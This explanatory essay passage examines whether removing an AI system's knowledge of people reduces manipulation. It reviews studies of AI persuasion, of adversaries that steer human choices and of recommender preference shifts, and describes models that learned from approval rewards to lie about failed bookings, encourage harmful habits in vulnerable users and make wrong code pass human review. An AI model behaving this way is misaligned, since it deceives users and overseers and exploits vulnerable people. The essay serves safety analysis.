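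A version about buses shows the difficulty. A resident wants frequent buses, short walks to the stop and late services, and prefers plan C because it adds late buses. The persuader wants plan A, and knows four things the resident doesn't: plan A makes buses more frequent, plan C makes walks longer, and plan B makes buses more frequent and walks shorter. After hearing only the first two facts, the resident switches to plan A, which now has one known advantage, while plan C has an advantage and a drawback. The resident would choose plan B after hearing all four.

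A persuader who reveals facts at random will seldom win. Of the nine facts in the game, two have to come out and two must not. After n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then picking both useful ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, with six picks.

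In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers assigned, and in the third they used their own values. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In half the conditions, the persuader could see the target's information and preferences, and in the other half it had to find them out. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

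| Target | o3, had to find out | People, had to find out | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Against people role-playing assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games.

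People were easier targets partly because they cooperated. They volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't need to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader. In the second experiment, the targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so much of this was ordinary persuasion that did them no harm. In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what people valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

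The later experiments are small. The third kept only 41 games with o3, because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit their stated values. In both experiments with people, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically reliable only when the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted.

None of this shows that a system can persuade without knowledge of people. o3 was trained on vast amounts of human text, which is full of rhetoric and ready-made arguments. Moore and colleagues suggest that training on mostly cooperative conversation may have prepared it to use the help people give. Its failure with the bot could also come from weak planning or from the bot's terse replies. The experiments do show that a low score on a demanding test of theory of mind is no evidence that a model is unpersuasive. A developer who removed a model's theory of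 mind would still have to test separately how persuasive it is.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments also suggest that understanding the listener matters less for persuasion than one might expect. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, then compared these people's opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. The table shows how much various changes to the model increased its effect on opinions.

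| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a second model that predicts changes of opinion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

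The personal data included people's age, politics and their own explanation of their views, yet no way of using it increased persuasion by as much as one point. Instructions based on psychological techniques did no better. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which persuades through extended personal conversation, were less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

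The number of checkable claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Many of the claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a large Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive.

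This is a problem for a developer who plans to filter out sales manuals and persuasion research. A model can persuade people with facts about an issue, without any special technique, and a model that plans bus services needs those facts for its job. It could overwhelm a consultation with figures about fuel, staffing and passenger numbers, some of them wrong. But all the models in these experiments had learned from human text how to hold a conversation and which facts count as reasons, so the results do not show what a model without that background could do.

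An AI's persuasiveness also depends on how quickly and how much it can write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders, including world debating champions. The models moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after training with the AI that had beaten them. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

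That limit cut the AI's effect on opinions by about 30% without removing any of its knowledge. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, so a slow channel is only a partial safeguard. Listeners also could not protect themselves by spotting falsehoods, because their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. The effects faded over time. When the researchers contacted people again, usually about ten months later, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

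### Steering people by watching what they choose

Other systems have learned to steer people without any text about them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built one from two neural networks. The first, a small model of people, learned from records of earlier players to predict choices in a simple task. The second, the adversary, was trained against the first by reinforcement learning until it could push the simulated choices towards a goal. The researchers then tested the adversary on new people.

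In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and each choice could win a reward. Before each turn, the adversary decided which square would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. It still got people to choose its preferred square 70% of the time. It tended to place rewards on that square when the person was about to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick that one.

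A second adversary was tested on a task in which people had to press a key for most symbols but hold back for a rare one. The adversary changed only when the rare symbol appeared and had no information about the individual player, but it raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can invest some of them with the adversary. The investment triples, and the adversary decides how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings learned to repay generously at first and then cut back, keeping everything in the last round. It learned this strategy, which confidence tricksters also use, from choices and payoffs alone.

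The first network is a model of people, learned only from their responses in one narrow task. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the squares task against a standard learning algorithm instead of this kind of model. When they tested that adversary on the model of people, the model chose the adversary's preferred square 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an adversary trained on the model itself. An even split would be 50%, so training against the generic learner produced less than a third of the bias. This suggests that general reasoning about agents is a poor substitute for data on people, at least in this task.

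Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see, have far more human responses to learn from, including clicks. Developers increasingly train them to keep users engaged over long periods. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that this rewards a system for making users' preferences easier to satisfy. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree, so even a system with no reward for planning ahead can shift users' preferences.

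These users were simulated, and the researchers note that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The result shows that the incentive exists and that a system with no concept of a person can act on it by choosing items from a list.

Some influence may be possible even without learning from people's responses. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to pictures, designed to fool image-recognition networks, also shift how people classify them. The effect is far weaker in people than in machines, so this looks like a minor risk, but removing knowledge of psychology from a system would not reduce it.

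### Learning from approval

Language models can learn from people's responses when developers train them on ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

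In another setting, users talked to the chatbot about personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot learned to identify these users from cues in what it could read about them, and it encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language would have missed this, because its scores were about the same as before training.

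Filtering the training conversations helped only partly. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

The users' feedback selected these tactics, but the tactics came from what the model already knew. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is manipulative. Ten thousand training conversations will then contain about ten examples for the reward to reinforce. If a model without knowledge of people produced one in a billion, the same conversations would almost certainly contain none. That model might still learn to manipulate users in small steps, for instance by becoming vaguer about errors before it stopped mentioning them.

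The model also had to understand the cues that showed which users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues observe that a model usually knows nothing about the paid reviewers who rate its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. Withholding information about individual reviewers therefore prevents a model from targeting individuals, however much it knows about people in general.

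A programming experiment shows that a little information about reviewers can be enough to mislead them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people who check a program usually try two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded a code model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Training hardly improved the share of correct programs, but the share that human reviewers accepted rose by 14.3 percentage points. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after. The programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the reviewers wrote.

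The model had already been trained on ordinary text and code, but its reward depended only on whether a program passed two tests. A model with no other knowledge of people could learn from the same reward that difficult cases go unchecked.

Wen and colleagues found similar effects on questions about long stories, but that evidence is weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The program that gave the rewards wasn't given the stories, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it against them.

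Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers or the programming experiment. However, they found that the training in the programming experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may be why the programs became dense and hard to read.

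The dispute is about what leads a model to mislead people. A model gains less from merely sounding right when it can earn its reward by giving correct answers. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. Changing the reward therefore lowers the risk without removing any knowledge of people.

### When learning can replace prior knowledge

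The systems that learned from responses differed in what they knew about people to begin with.

| Case | Prior knowledge of people | Responses it learned from | Reason to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues; both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues | Human text | The listener's replies | Instructions |
| Williams and colleagues | Human text | Simulated approval | Reward for approval |
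| Wen and colleagues, programming | Code and human text | Results of two easy tests | Reward for passing |
| Carroll and colleagues | None | Simulated clicks | Reward for engagement |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | None | Records of people's choices | Reward for the intended behaviour |

The systems without prior knowledge had only a few possible actions, such as placing a reward on the left or the right. Trial and error can cover such a small range. A system that writes paragraphs has far more options, so it needs prior knowledge to find the few that might influence a reader.

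The number of responses also matters. Suppose a planner tries two summaries of a plan, and residents approve it 50% of the time with one and 60% with the other. By the usual statistical standards, the planner would need nearly 400 responses to each summary to tell reliably which works better. A popular app collects that many clicks in seconds, but a council might hold only one consultation a year. Dezfouli and colleagues considered training their adversary directly on people but rejected the idea because it would have needed too many slow interactions.

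Removing prior knowledge of people should reduce manipulation most when a system writes freely but rarely gets feedback. Training is the main exception, because it can include many thousands of graded attempts.

### The risks that removal lowers and the ones it leaves

Removal most plausibly lowers the risk of deception planned before any contact with people. Shah, for example, thought a system ignorant of people could hardly plan a treacherous turn. The evidence for this is indirect. o3 failed against the bot when it couldn't work out what the bot knew, and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary lost most of its influence when it had practised on the wrong kind of learner. Nobody has tested a highly capable planner that lacks knowledge of people.

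Removing knowledge of people should also make a system's first attempt at manipulation clumsier, which gives overseers a chance to notice it. This would support the argument that people's approval of a design is better evidence about it if the system cannot predict their judgments. The benefit shrinks with each round of feedback the system receives.

The remaining risks need other safeguards. Removing knowledge of people does little to prevent manipulation when a system is rewarded for engagement or approval, because the system can learn what earns the reward. Developers can instead reward results that a computer or laboratory checks, provided the check has no predictable gaps. Limiting the length and speed of the system's messages to the public can reduce how many claims it makes. Someone who wants to manipulate others can also give a less knowledgeable model a script and use it to reach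 thousands of people.

A developer can remove a planner's knowledge of residents and can also avoid rewarding it for their approval. These safeguards can fail independently, so a planner with both is safer than one with only the first. If the developer fails to remove all the knowledge, the planner still has little reason to use what remains.

### What an ignorant system gets wrong

A system can also harm people because it doesn't understand them. A planner asked to shorten the average bus journey might close the stops outside a care home, where passengers board slowly. It would have no hostile aim and would not know that some of these passengers cannot walk to the next stop. If told to "keep the hospital route", it might keep only one bus a day, at four in the morning. Self-play agents that cooperate badly with people also lack an understanding of them.

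The planner would also be less able to notice gaps in its instructions or ask useful questions about them. As systems act with less supervision, the resulting mistakes could cause more harm before anyone corrects them.

The same knowledge of people can often be used to harm or protect them. Williams and colleagues' model exploited vulnerable users by relying on cues that a chatbot could also use to judge when to be more careful. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same model of people to train another adversary for the trust game, but rewarded it for making both sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap. For example, if a person invested 10 of the 20 units, it typically returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each side with about 20.

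Carroll and colleagues' remedy for recommender systems also depends on knowledge of people. Before releasing a new recommender, the developer trains a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would change under the new system and under random recommendations. If a user would come to value a video at 0.9 under the new system but at only 0.3 under random recommendations, the difference of 0.6 is treated as a penalty. In simulation, a recommender trained to keep this penalty low avoided manipulative shifts in preferences and still held users' attention.

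A developer could use that model of users only in the inspection and give the recommender just the resulting penalty. But the penalty is also feedback about people, and a capable system could learn from it which kinds of influence the inspection misses.
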